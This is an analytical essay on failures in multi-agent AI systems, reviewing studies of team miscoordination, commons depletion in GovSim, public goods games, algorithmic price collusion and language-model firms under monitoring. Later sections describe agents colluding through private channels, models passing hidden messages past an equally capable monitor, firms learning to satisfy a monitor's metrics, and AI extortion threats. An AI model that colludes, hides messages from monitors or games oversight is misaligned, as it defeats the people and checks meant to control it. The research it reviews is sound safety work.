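Nobody knows the best possible score on a realistic coding task, so the shortfall is hard to compute directly. Comparing the team with a single agent gives a lower bound. A team could in principle let one member do all the work, so if it scores worse than one agent with the same model and budget, it has fallen short of its own optimum by at least the difference. This assumes the team's design lets one member use the whole budget, which is not always true.

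Teams often miscoordinate by this test. *Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang et al., 2026) compared six team designs with one single-agent system on ten benchmarks of reasoning, coding and tool use. One design, EvoAgent, scored 79.70%, against 76.65% for the single agent. The other five scored 1.71 to 8.76 percentage points below the single agent. One of these five, in which agents debate their answers, beat the single agent by 9.67 points on one coding benchmark, but trailed it by 1.96 points overall and used 1.39 times as many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes).

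*PACE* (2026) pooled results from many studies. Teams of agents beat a single attempt by one model in 37% of 358 comparisons, and beat a baseline built from one model's sampled answers in 24% of 360. One study supplied 180 of the 358 comparisons, but single agents still did better on average when each study counted equally.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to expect this. They start from the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing a message cannot add information about its source. If one agent reads ten documents and sends a summary to a second, the second has no access to anything the summary leaves out. A single agent that keeps all ten in view has at least as much information to work with, provided it makes full use of what it has read. In their experiments on questions that require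 linking several facts, single agents matched or beat teams with the same reasoning budget across three model families.

According to *PACE*, teams in these experiments beat the single agent by 0.077 on average when the budget was 100 tokens, which cut off the single agent's reasoning. At 500 tokens or more, the single agent led by 0.012 to 0.035. By Tran and Kiela's argument, teams should also catch up when a single agent starts to lose track of a long context.

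The two sides disagree about that proviso. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models it as a tradeoff, in which an agent becomes less reliable as its task goes on but each handover to a fresh agent adds errors. Suppose a fresh agent errs on 1% of steps, an agent deep into a long task errs on 5%, and each handover adds 3 points. A chain of agents that do one step each then errs on about 4% of steps, so it does better than a single agent on a long enough task. If each handover added 5 points, the chain would never do better. The paper also cites a system that completed a million-step task without an error by giving each step to a separate agent.

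*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that teams tend to help when the work splits into parallel parts and hurt when each step depends on the one before.

### Protocols, conventions and models of the partner

Hammond and colleagues suggest three remedies. The most obvious is better communication, but an agent must first notice that there is something to coordinate on, and both agents must connect the same words to the same actions. If their tools work differently, "archive the file" may mean a different action to each agent. A protocol that standardizes message formats helps with part of this problem.

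Cemri and colleagues doubt that it helps enough. The errors between agents in their data occurred inside single systems, where all the agents wrote to one another in ordinary language. The agents lacked a sense of what their partners needed to know. Strict formats also cause failures. *MASLab* (2025) examined AgentVerse, a system in which a model must list the agents to recruit in a set format. With a 14-billion-parameter model, formatting mistakes caused 53% of the failures on one benchmark and 57% on another.

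If agents cannot communicate, they need a convention. Designers can choose one, or agents can develop one over time. Hammond and colleagues cite experiments in which learning agents established conventions and switched between them, even when this somewhat hindered their own objectives. They also cite work suggesting that "silly rules", which have no direct effect on anyone's payoff, can make a group more robust by giving its members more information about one another. But a convention only works among agents that share it, and the driving models in the ambulance experiment each had a good convention but did not share one.

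The third remedy is for each agent to predict what its partner will do. Hammond and colleagues suggest that this may be easier for agents built on the same model. It may also matter which agent does the reasoning. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) found that a team of 8-billion-parameter models could match a single 32-billion-parameter model on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, when the agent directing the team reasoned before it acted. Without that reasoning, the results were mixed.

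### Do better models coordinate better?

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as models improve. Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better models will not be enough, because even organisations of capable people fail when they are badly structured. To test this, they changed the design of ChatDev, a system whose agents play the staff of a software company, without changing the model. Clearer roles raised its success rate on 32 programming tasks from 25.0% to 34.4%, and a loop that sent work back until a senior agent approved it raised the rate to 40.6%. Those gains amount to only three and five extra tasks. On a standard coding benchmark, the same changes raised the score from 89.6% to only 90.3% and 91.5%.

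Their own data give some support to the other view. They ran ChatDev and MetaGPT on 100 tasks each, with a weaker and a stronger open model. Their combined counts for both systems are as follows.

| Category | CodeLlama, 7 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-Coder, 32 billion parameters | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | 665 | 281 | 58% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | 418 | 66 | 84% |
| Task verification | 298 | 159 | 47% |

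Failures between agents fell the most, as Hammond and colleagues would predict. But this compares only two models, which differ in more than size and are both old. System design also made a large difference. With GPT-4o in both systems, MetaGPT had 60 to 68% fewer failures than ChatDev in the first two categories but 1.56 times as many in verification.

The comparisons with single agents are harder to interpret. Better models also improve the single agent, so a team can coordinate better than last year's team and still be a poor choice. None of these studies ran the test that would settle the question, which is to try the same team design on successive generations of models with a single-agent control each time.

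The evidence is less encouraging for agents that cannot talk. Among Hu and colleagues' other-play agents, those with the simplest networks cooperated almost perfectly with separately trained partners. Scores dropped as the networks became more complex, because the agents had found different strategies. The lever game suggests why skill alone may not help. Even a very capable agent cannot predict which of nine identical levers a stranger will pull. It can work out that the 0.9 lever is the safe choice, but that only helps if the stranger has done the same.

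## Conflict: different goals, lost gains

Agents that share a goal fail because they misjudge what their partners will do. When their goals partly differ, an agent may predict its partners perfectly and still have a reason to act in a way that leaves them all worse off. Hammond and colleagues count any mixed-motive outcome that falls short of the Pareto frontier as conflict.

The paper's mildest example is an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest. People could always do this by telephone, but hardly anyone bothers. AI makes it easier to act on the same selfish motive. If thousands of assistants did it every evening, restaurants would appear fully booked while tables stood empty, and most diners would be worse off than if each had booked one table.

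### Five agents and one lake

The problem is clearer with shared resources. Suppose a lake holds 100 units of fish. Each month five agents fish, and then the remaining stock doubles, up to the lake's limit of 100. If each agent takes 10 units, the remaining 50 grow back to 100, and the agents can repeat this indefinitely. If each takes 15, only 25 remain, and they grow to 50. In the second month the agents try to take 75 again and empty the lake.

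| Month | Stock if each takes 10 | Catch per agent | Stock if each tries to take 15 | Catch per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 100 | 15 |
| 2 | 100 | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| 3 | 100 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total after 12 months | | 120 | | 25 |

Nobody wants the right-hand result, but each agent has a reason to act in ways that lead to it. Suppose one agent takes an extra unit from the full lake. That unit would have become two by the next month, so the group must catch two fewer to refill the lake. If the five share this loss equally, the agent that took the unit gains 1 and loses 0.4, while the other four each lose 0.4 and gain nothing. The main deterrent should be the risk of provoking the others. Hammond and colleagues point out that when one agent over-exploits a resource, others often take more as well, and the resource collapses faster.

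### GovSim

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, turned this lake into GovSim, a test for language models. They added two scenarios with the same arithmetic, one in which shepherds share a pasture and another in which factory owners pollute a river. Each month the agents choose privately how much to take, then see one another's choices and talk. A run succeeds if the resource lasts 12 months.

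Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models. The best, GPT-4o, succeeded in 8 of its 15 runs (53.3%, which Hammond and colleagues round up to 54%). Eight of the 13 models in the main results never succeeded. Llama-3-8B exhausted every resource in the first month.

These models are now old, but the findings about why they failed are still useful. Communication cut overuse by 21%. Models that were better at forming beliefs about other agents lasted longer (a correlation of 0.83). Asking the agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did also helped groups last significantly longer. But when the researchers added a newcomer that cared only about its own profit and knew nothing of the earlier months, GPT-4o's success rate fell to 33.3%.

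Piatti and colleagues attribute most of the failures to models not working out the long-term effects of their actions. This makes GovSim an awkward example of conflict. An agent in a group that empties the lake in the first month gets 20 units instead of 120, so it does badly even by selfish standards. The result counts as conflict because it is off the Pareto frontier, but failures of competence are supposed to come under the risk factors. Some of GovSim's collapses are probably due more to bad planning than to clashing interests.

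### Newer models and bigger groups

Planning has improved since then. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) ran a version of the fishery with eight more recent models. Each agent needs 7 units a month to survive, and the full lake can supply 10. In 52.5% of 40 runs, the group lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving. This result is not comparable with GPT-4o's nearly identical figure, because Rehm averaged over eight models, used only the fishery, GovSim's easiest scenario, and counted a run as a failure if even one agent starved.

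GPT-5.4 Mini succeeded in all five of its runs, while Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in none, and its runs ended after 2.6 rounds on average. Extreme overharvesting by single agents had almost disappeared, with one agent taking more than the whole group's sustainable catch in at most 1.08% of harvests. But the groups still took too much in about a fifth of rounds.

Rehm then let the agents write laws as short computer programs, test them and pass them by majority vote. Success rose to 75.0%, though the improvement was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

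In a harsher version, the lake shrank until it could supply only 28 units a month, enough for four of the five agents. Even with law-making, only 1 run in 40 avoided starvation. The agents often drafted laws to expel members, which would have saved the rest, but then voted those laws down. Turning on extended reasoning raised the success rate to 27.5%, and the group expelled someone in all eleven successful runs. Giving the group a shared treasury of 100 units at the start also raised the rate to 27.5%, and ten of the eleven successful groups with a treasury kept all five members.

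Two other studies from 2026 are less encouraging. *Draining the Energy Commons* gave four agents a shared energy reserve and told each to keep its own electricity running, without telling them to preserve the reserve. According to Rehm, the agents drew it down like impatient optimisers.

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of group size. They had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write strategies under either a selfish or a collective instruction, then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and instruction of better-earning peers. In a shared-resource game, welfare fell from 91% in groups of 4 to 15% in groups of 64, where 0% is the worst possible total and 100% the best. In two other dilemmas, it fell from 65% to 4% and from 57% to 23%.

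Small groups probably did better in the shared-resource game because some of them consisted entirely of cooperative agents and earned so much that others copied them. A group of 64 nearly always has enough selfish agents to spoil the result. The strategies were fixed programs that could not communicate, so the study provides little evidence about agents that can negotiate. But many real agents can't negotiate either. Willis and colleagues note that AI crawlers competing to download training data have already knocked some small code-hosting sites offline.

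### Does reasoning make agents more cooperative?

Early evidence suggested it does the opposite. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had groups of seven agents play 15 rounds of a public goods game. Each agent received 20 tokens a round and chose how many to put into a common pool, which grew by 60% and was split equally. A contributed token was worth 1.6 to the group but only 0.23 to the contributor if all seven used the same pool. Agents could also join an institution whose members paid to reward or punish one another. If everyone contributed everything, each would earn 52 tokens a round, compared with 40 if nobody contributed.

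| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.71 | 46.83 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.88 | 41.40 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.34 | 45.71 |
| GPT-4o | 13.71 | 48.07 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.57 | 36.95 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.07 | 41.47 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.28 | 43.71 |
| o1-preview | 9.24 | 43.49 |
| o1-mini | 5.39 | 39.83 |

Every reasoning model contributed less than every traditional one. But o3-mini agents contributed more and earned less at higher reasoning effort. At high effort, they earned less than if nobody had contributed, presumably because they spent so much on punishing one another. A group whose contributions look cooperative can therefore still be far from the frontier.

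By 2026 the gap between the two kinds of model had closed, and both defected. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six recent models on one-off dilemmas in *CoopEval*, including a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets 0. The models defected consistently, with or without reasoning.

These results are compatible with Rehm's if reasoning mainly helps a model see what serves its own interest. Self-interest favors defection in a one-off dilemma, but often favors restraint on a lake that must last twelve rounds. The o1 models don't fit this explanation neatly, since they contributed little in a game of fifteen rounds. Reasoning did not help every model in Rehm's study either. Qwen 3.5 Flash reached the end of the harsher game in three of five runs without reasoning and in none with it.

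Hammond and colleagues also discuss an argument for cooperating in a one-off game, because many AI agents will meet near-copies of themselves. If my opponent reasons as I do, it will probably make the same choice. With the payoffs above, and a probability p that the two choices match, cooperating has an expected payoff of 2p and defecting 3 − 2p, so cooperating is better when p exceeds three-quarters. Decision theorists disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, because choosing to cooperate does not cause the copy to cooperate. The models in CoopEval's one-off games did not act on this reasoning.

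### Simulated nations

Hammond and colleagues regard armed conflict as perhaps the most worrying case. Palantir, a US data company, has already built military planning tools on language models. If commanders rely on such tools to interpret events and recommend actions, a crisis could escalate faster than anyone intended.

The main evidence is a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, who put AI agents in charge of eight simulated nations and tested five off-the-shelf language models. All five escalated in some form, even though peaceful options were available. Arms races developed quickly, even from a neutral start. Hammond and colleagues also cite work showing that models often respond more aggressively than humans in military simulations and make inconsistent decisions in crises.

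This is a good reason not to give such models authority over weapons, but it is weak evidence about what current systems would do. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and a model playing a national leader in a text simulation may behave differently from one advising a real commander. Not all escalation is conflict in the report's sense, either. Mutual arming is, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but an unopposed annexation can lie on the Pareto frontier because reversing it would make the aggressor worse off.

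Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that AI might also make crises safer. A robust system could take in more information than a human staff, consider more possible outcomes and give better estimates of its own uncertainty.

### Paying each other to cooperate

One remedy is to let agents change each other's payoffs. Suppose two agents facing CoopEval's Prisoner's Dilemma sign a contract under which anyone who defects against a cooperator pays that cooperator 2. The payoffs become:

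| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| A defects | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

A now gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. The contract adds no money to the game, and if both cooperate, neither pays the other. Both should want to sign, since without the contract they can expect 1 each.

A mediator can get the same result without payments. Suppose each agent can hand its decision to a neutral program, which cooperates for both if both delegate and defects for an agent that delegates alone. Delegating is then never worse for an agent than defecting, and if its partner also delegates, it gets 2 instead of 1.

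Tewolde and colleagues compared contracts and mediators with two older methods, repeated play and reputation. In theory, all four can sustain any outcome that every player prefers to an equilibrium of the original game. With language models, contracts and mediators worked best, and repeated play lost most of its effect when agents kept changing partners. Cooperation under these mechanisms increased in simulated populations where higher-earning models became more common. Willis and colleagues found that cooperation fell when users copied high earners, but their games had no contracts or mediators.

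Hammond and colleagues also describe agents that learn how much to pay others for better behaviour, and system designers who learn which rewards to give. All of these methods require somebody to observe each agent's actions and enforce the payment. A marketplace operator may be able to do this, but the owner of a small website visited by anonymous crawlers usually cannot.

### Anticipating how others learn

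Even when agents cannot pay each other, an agent can influence its partners through its own behaviour. An ordinary learning agent treats its partner's strategy as fixed and adjusts its own to raise its payoff. When two such agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma, each soon learns that it gets a higher payoff by defecting.

In opponent shaping, an agent accounts for its partner's learning. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the two agents' strategies and V₁ and V₂ their expected payoffs, an ordinary learner changes θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A shaping agent changes θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + η ∂V₂/∂θ₂), where the added term is the partner's next learning step and η sets its size. That step depends on θ₁, so the agent can influence what its partner learns in ways that raise its own payoff.

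If the two meet repeatedly and the shaping agent copies its partner's last move, the partner gives up 1 each time it cooperates but gains 2 in the next round. The partner therefore learns to cooperate, and both get 2 a round instead of 1.

Unfortunately, the same skill can also be used for exploitation. If the shaping agent reciprocates only six in ten of its partner's cooperative moves, the partner still gets back 1.2 for each 1 it gives up, so it still learns to cooperate. The shaping agent now averages 2.4 a round and its partner 1.2, slightly more than the partner would get under mutual defection. A simple learner has no way to hold out for more.

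Hammond and colleagues said in 2025 that these methods worked only for relatively simple learning agents in simple environments, and that nobody had really transferred them to language models. They also cautioned against remedies that require every agent to use the same learning algorithm, because competing companies would build their agents separately.

### Agreeing on a split

Often two agents both want a deal but disagree about which one. Suppose A has a boat and B holds the only licence to fish a lake. Together they can land 50 units a month. Without a deal, A can earn 10 elsewhere and B earns nothing. Every division of the 50 units is Pareto efficient, so they can't use Pareto efficiency to choose one.

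John Nash proposed in 1950 that bargaining parties should pick the deal that makes the product of their gains as large as possible. Each party's gain is what it gets from the deal minus what it would get without one.

| A's share | B's share | A's gain | B's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 15 | 25 | 375 |
| 30 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 400 |
| 35 | 15 | 25 | 15 | 375 |

The Nash solution is 30 for A and 20 for B. A gets more because it has a better alternative.

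Two agents that both use this rule and agree on the facts will make matching demands and avoid a breakdown. The deal may still fail if each can exaggerate the value of its alternatives, as the routing agents could exaggerate the urgency of their parcels.

Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a rival rule in 1975 that gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain. In the example above, it gives the same answer as Nash's rule. But if B can sell no more than 15 units a month, Nash's rule gives A 35 and B 15, while Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives A about 39.1 and B about 10.9. If A's developer chose Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule and B's developer chose Nash's, the agents would demand a total of 54.1 units when only 50 exist. Although each demand would be principled, the conflict could leave A with 10 and B with nothing.

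### Waste, fairness and threats

The definition of conflict also covers trivial waste. Suppose five agents each take 10 units a month from the lake for 12 months, which GovSim would score as perfectly efficient. If nothing after the twelfth month matters to them, they could have emptied the lake that month and taken 20 units each. Everyone would have finished with 130 units instead of 120, so strictly speaking their restraint counts as a conflict.

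Hammond and colleagues accept that many conflicts have low stakes, so it makes sense to measure how much is lost. Every agent's catch could have been 8% higher in the well-run lake, and more than five times higher in the lake where everyone tried to take 15.

A more serious objection is that an outcome on the frontier can be unfair, as when the delivery van never gets the bridge. When Rehm's shrunken lake could feed only four agents, a group that expelled the fifth could reach the frontier, since taking it back would leave the others short. The outcome in which an exploitative shaping agent leaves its partner with 1.2 is also on the frontier, because the partner could do better only if the exploiter did worse.

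Hammond and colleagues list extortion as an instance of conflict. Their examples are threats to reveal private information gathered by AI surveillance, or to hack another AI system and limit its resources. They warn that such threats could become easier to make and more common if AI improves cyberattacks faster than defences.

In the boat and licence example, suppose A can credibly threaten to sabotage B's other business at a cost to B of 20 units a month. B's alternative to a deal is now −20, and the product of the gains is largest when A gets 40 and B gets 10. B pays, A does not carry out the threat, and B gets 10 units a month less than it would have without the threat. They still land and share all 50 units, so the outcome is on the frontier and, by the report's definition, no conflict has occurred.

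The best reply is that extortion usually involves losses. If A spends 3 units a month keeping the threat ready, it ends up with 37 and B with 10, and both would prefer a peaceful split of 38 and 12. Even without that expense, some victims refuse to pay. If one in ten does and A carries out the threat, leaving A with 10 and B with −20, then on average A gets 37 and B gets 7, and both would be better off with a certain 40 and 10. Extortion as a practice is therefore off the frontier, even if many individual payments are on it, which is probably the best justification for listing it under conflict.

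But this reply covers only the waste. An extortionist that can better judge what its victims will pay needs to carry out fewer threats. If AI systems became very good at this, conflict as the report defines it would fall, but victims would lose just as much. Anyone monitoring a market of agents would need a second test, alongside the Pareto frontier, to detect those losses.

One possible test for extortion is whether the threatened action would leave the other party worse off than if the two had never dealt with each other. If A threatens to take its boat elsewhere, that is ordinary bargaining, because B would get nothing, as it would have without A. Threatening sabotage is extortion, because it would leave B at −20.

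The test works less well for the shared lake, where the agents affect one another whether or not they make a deal. Suppose one of the five demands 15 units a month and threatens to fish the lake empty otherwise. The others would be better off if it had never come, but that would also be true if it quietly took its 10. Whether the demand is extortion depends on how much each agent is entitled to catch, which can't be determined from the payoffs alone.

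## Collusion: unwanted cooperation

Two sellers in a price war miss gains they could have shared, which is conflict. If they end the price war and both charge more, they capture those gains at their customers' expense, which is collusion.

Collusion is explicit if the parties communicate and tacit if they don't. Two petrol station owners who settle a price by telephone collude explicitly. If each only watches the other's sign, and has learned that the other will match any cut within the hour, they may collude tacitly by keeping prices high.

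### What changes with AI

Hammond and colleagues describe three ways AI collusion could differ from the usual secret deal between rivals. First, the systems may not intend to collude, as with the simple trading algorithms mentioned earlier.

Explicit and tacit collusion are also hard to tell apart, because it is unclear what counts as communication between programs. Two decisions can be correlated only if information has passed somewhere, but it may have passed long before the agents met. Suppose two shops run copies of the same model, and each copy sets a price of 9.99 because it predicts that the other will do the same. An investigator would find no message between the shops, because the common cause is the model's training.

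Finally, agents that share a goal can collude without any rivalry to overcome, like the route planner and the record checker whose rewards both depended on on-time deliveries. Competition authorities often break cartels by offering leniency to the first member that confesses, which works because each member has a reason to betray the others. Agents with the same goal have no such reason. The same problem threatens safety methods in which one AI system checks another, because these methods assume that the two will not cooperate.

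### Two algorithms in one market

Much of the debate about tacit collusion between algorithms goes back to an experiment in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). Two simulated firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make. In every period, each firm picks one of 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97 without seeing the other's choice. If the firms competed only once, the Nash equilibrium price would be about 1.47. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.93.

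A simple learning program called a Q-learner sets each firm's price. It keeps a table with a row for each pair of prices from the previous period (15 × 15 = 225 rows) and a column for each price it could charge now. Each of the 3,375 cells holds an estimate of the total profit that will follow, with each later period counting 5% less than the one before. After every period the program updates the cell it has just used:

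new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + 0.95 × best estimate in the next row)

Here α is the learning rate, which is 0.15 in the version that Calvano and colleagues studied most closely. The program picks prices at random at first, then does so less and less often until it always picks the price with the highest estimate. Nobody tells it how demand works or that it should cooperate, and the two programs can communicate only through their prices.

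To measure the result, Calvano and colleagues compare profits with two benchmarks:

collusion index = (observed profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The index is 0 when firms earn competitive profits and 1 when they collude perfectly. If firms would earn 100 under competition and 200 as a monopoly but actually earn 180, the index is 80/100 = 0.8. Across 10,000 combinations of learning settings, the average index ranged from 0.7 to 0.9. In the main version, it was 0.85 over 1,000 runs.

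To see why neither program undercuts the other, Calvano and colleagues took pairs that had finished learning, forced one program to cut its price for a single period, and observed what followed. The table shows profits, multiplied by 100, calculated with their demand formula for a pair that had settled on a price of 1.78.

| Period | Price of the program that cuts | Rival's price | Profit of the program that cuts |
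|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 1.78 | 1.78 | 32 |
| Forced cut | 1.58 | 1.78 | 35 |
| Next period | 1.55 | 1.54 | 25 |

The cut earns 3 extra immediately and costs 7 in the next period, and prices take a few more periods to recover. As the program learns, its estimates come to reflect this sequence. If it keeps charging 1.78 and earns 32 forever, the discounted total is 32/0.05 = 640. Suppose the price war costs it 25 in all. The row it lands in after a cut is then worth 615, so the cut is worth 35 + 0.95 × 615, or about 619. The high price has the higher estimate, so the program keeps charging it.

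The illustration fits what Calvano and colleagues measured. A forced price cut from 1.78 reduced a program's discounted profit by 3 to 4% on average, and more than 95% of the cuts they tested were unprofitable. When they greatly reduced the weight on future profits, so that a later price war hardly mattered, the index fell to 0.16. Programs with no memory of past prices, which cannot react to a cut, also priced almost competitively. Collusion weakened with more firms but did not disappear, with an index of 0.64 for three firms and 0.56 for four.

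### Is it really punishment?

Many economists reserve the word "collusion" for high prices that firms sustain by rewarding restraint and punishing price cuts. High prices can last if punishment makes undercutting unprofitable. But if pricing programs have merely failed to find a profitable cut, a better program could exploit them and competition should return. Calvano and colleagues concluded that punishment sustained the high prices in their study.

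Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) dispute this in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. They trained 1,024 pairs in the same market and reproduced both the high prices and the price war after a forced cut. They then switched learning off and ran more tests. In 960 pairs, a forced price rise also made the rival drop its price, which is odd if the price drops are punishment for undercutting. In 914 pairs, the programs returned to the same long-run prices from every starting point, so they would return after any disturbance.

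Calvano and colleagues had reported a similar result: in 92% of their runs, prices returned to their long-run levels from any starting point. They took this as a sign that the programs had learned to restart cooperation. They also pointed out that after a small forced cut, both prices first fell below the level of the cut, which would be unlikely if the system were drifting mechanically back to rest. The path of prices can therefore support either learned cooperation or mechanical drift, and a better test is whether cheating is profitable.

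The two studies got very different results on that test. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso agree that a one-period price cut usually loses money, as it did in 92% of their pairs. But the best possible series of prices against each frozen rival raised profits by 17.5% on average. Calvano and colleagues had found that their programs gave up only 0.2% by not playing the best reply, and that about half of the runs were Nash equilibria. Training may explain part of the gap. Calvano and colleagues let each pair learn until its strategies had stayed the same for 100,000 periods, while Lopes de Moraes and De Losso stopped after 2 million steps. They reran their tests on only five pairs trained in the original way.

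Results differ with other learning methods. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, studied newer algorithms that can set any price instead of choosing from a list. In his successful simulations, punishment discouraged price cuts. Where it didn't, the gain from cheating was typically only a few hundredths of a percent. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learners can keep prices high forever without any punishment.

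No one in this dispute denies that the prices are high, and buyers pay them whatever the cause. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found an index of 0.67, but they calculated it from prices rather than profits. Profit changes little near the monopoly price, so 0.67 in prices corresponds to about 0.86 in profits, almost exactly the original figure.

### Petrol stations in Germany

Simulations show only that learned collusion is possible. The best-known field evidence comes from Germany, where petrol stations began widely adopting adaptive pricing software in 2017. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2020 working paper by Assad and colleagues, which found that adoption raised margins over wholesale prices by 28% in markets with two stations and by 9% across all markets with more than one. According to *Learning to Charge More*, the 2024 version found that margins rose only in markets with more than one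 station.

The study's most informative result is that margins did not rise at monopoly stations. If the software had raised margins just by predicting demand better, they should have risen there too, so the effect must work through competition. Hammond and colleagues write that the results "strongly suggest" that the algorithms adapted in order to collude, which goes a little further than the data support. A station gains little from a price cut that its rival's software matches within minutes, so fast reactions alone could weaken competition, even if neither program had learned anything about the other.

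### Language models as firms

Unlike a Q-learner, which needs a long time to fill its table, a language model starts with information about business from its training text. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer reported in 2024 that pricing agents built on language models reach above-competitive prices without instructions to collude.

In another 2024 experiment, by Lin and colleagues, firms chose quantities instead of prices. Two firms run by GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 each made two products for 50 rounds. One firm could make the first product for 40 per unit and the second for 50, and the other firm's costs were reversed. The price of each product was 100 minus half its total quantity. The firms could not send messages, but they kept notes and saw past results. In all ten runs with these costs, each firm came to specialise in the product it could make more cheaply, often making roughly 80 units of it and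 5 of the other.

Lin and colleagues call this market division. The pattern does resemble a cartel that has split up a territory, but the numbers are less alarming.

| | Total units of each product | Price | Profit per firm per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 73 | 63.33 | 1,444 |
| Split of about 80 and 5 | 85 | 57.50 | 1,438 |
| Perfect collusion | 60 | 70.00 | 1,800 |

With the 80–5 split, customers pay less than in the competitive equilibrium, and the collusion index is about −0.02. The firms specialise, but they produce too much to profit from it.

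This affects how to read *Institutional AI*, a larger 2026 study of language models colluding in markets. It repeated this experiment with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in same-model and mixed pairs. It scored each run from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe collusion), based on how much each firm specialised and how much one firm dominated each product. The 80–5 split above would count as severe on its thresholds.

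The study compared three sets of rules, with 90 runs each. Under the first, firms simply maximised profit. Under the second, each firm's prompt contained a written ban on collusion. Under the third, a separate program monitored the market and issued warnings, then fines of 35 to 100% of a round's profit, then suspensions. The researchers published the program's rules as a graph of permitted steps, which they call a governance graph.

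| Rules | Mean score (0–4) | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 50.0% |
| Written ban | 3.02 | 44.4% |
| Monitoring and fines | 1.82 | 5.6% |

The written ban had almost no effect, and GPT-5 Mini's average score was worse with it (3.60) than without it (2.93). Monitoring and fines improved the score for every pairing. A fine deters collusion if its size multiplied by the chance of detection is at least the gain. If collusion earns an extra 20 per round and the monitor catches it one time in four, the fine must be at least 80.

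The monitor, however, looked for specialisation and market dominance, and the researchers scored the runs on the same two measures. Firms that learned to avoid whatever the monitor penalised would score well even if their customers gained nothing. Total profits fell by 16%, but the fines account for part of that. Measuring the prices buyers paid would have been more convincing. The study does show that agents respond to penalties even when they ignore instructions.

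### Cliques inside a team

Collusion can also happen in a group that is supposed to cooperate. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave teams of language models a joint task, such as dividing up software work, scheduling meetings or moving patients and supplies between hospitals. The agents talked on a shared channel and then acted. In some runs, two randomly chosen agents also had a private channel, with no hint that they should misuse it.

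Such cases do not fit neatly into the two-question grid, which places collusion where people want agents to compete. Here the whole team should cooperate, but two members should not cooperate against the rest. The grid still works if one applies its questions to the pair instead of the team.

Nakamura and colleagues looked for collusion in two ways. A language model read the messages and scored them from 0 to 5. The researchers also compared how much the pair and the other agents each lost by not making their best available choices. If the pair lost less than the others, it had gained an advantage.

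| Change after adding a private channel | No further instruction | Told to maximise the pair's joint reward |
|---|---|---|
| Models whose pairs gained an advantage | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose message score rose by 1 or more | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

If the private channel had no effect, about half the models would still show some gain by chance, so a gain in 11 of 19 is weak evidence of an effect. Averaged over all models, the channel raised the message score by 0.51 (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71), but the average gain in advantage was 0.31, with an interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so it could easily be zero. Nakamura and colleagues then ran 50 trials with GPT-4.1 mini and did find a gain, but they had picked that model because it had already shown a large one.

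The message scores also call for some caution. The judging model's scores agreed fairly well with human ratings on the simple question of whether collusion occurred, but less well on more detailed questions. One private message printed as an example of the uninstructed case only proposes how to divide the tasks to avoid duplicated work. Nakamura and colleagues also concede that they cannot separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having an extra channel for planning.

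So far, then, there is weak evidence that agents in ordinary teams collude spontaneously, and much stronger evidence that they will try to collude when told to. Some agents that were told to collude still failed, because they planned together in private and then chose actions that didn't help them. Success also depended on the agents' roles. In the hospital task, pairs that included the agent in charge of supplies achieved their aims more reliably than pairs of ordinary departments.

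Short simulated tasks may also miss what happens in longer, less controlled work. Nakamura and colleagues cite the July 2026 Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents coordinated through message boards, as a reason to study the problem.

### Does collusion grow with capability?

Some evidence supports the earlier argument that skills which help agents coordinate should also help them collude. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which one language model tried to pass a hidden message to another past a monitoring model of equal ability. GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time, GPT-3.5 18% and GPT-2 not at all.

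But models that can collude don't necessarily do so. In Nakamura and colleagues' main test, larger models tended to gain less from a private channel than smaller ones. Perhaps larger models follow the team's stated goal more faithfully, or perhaps their teams left less room for a pair to gain.

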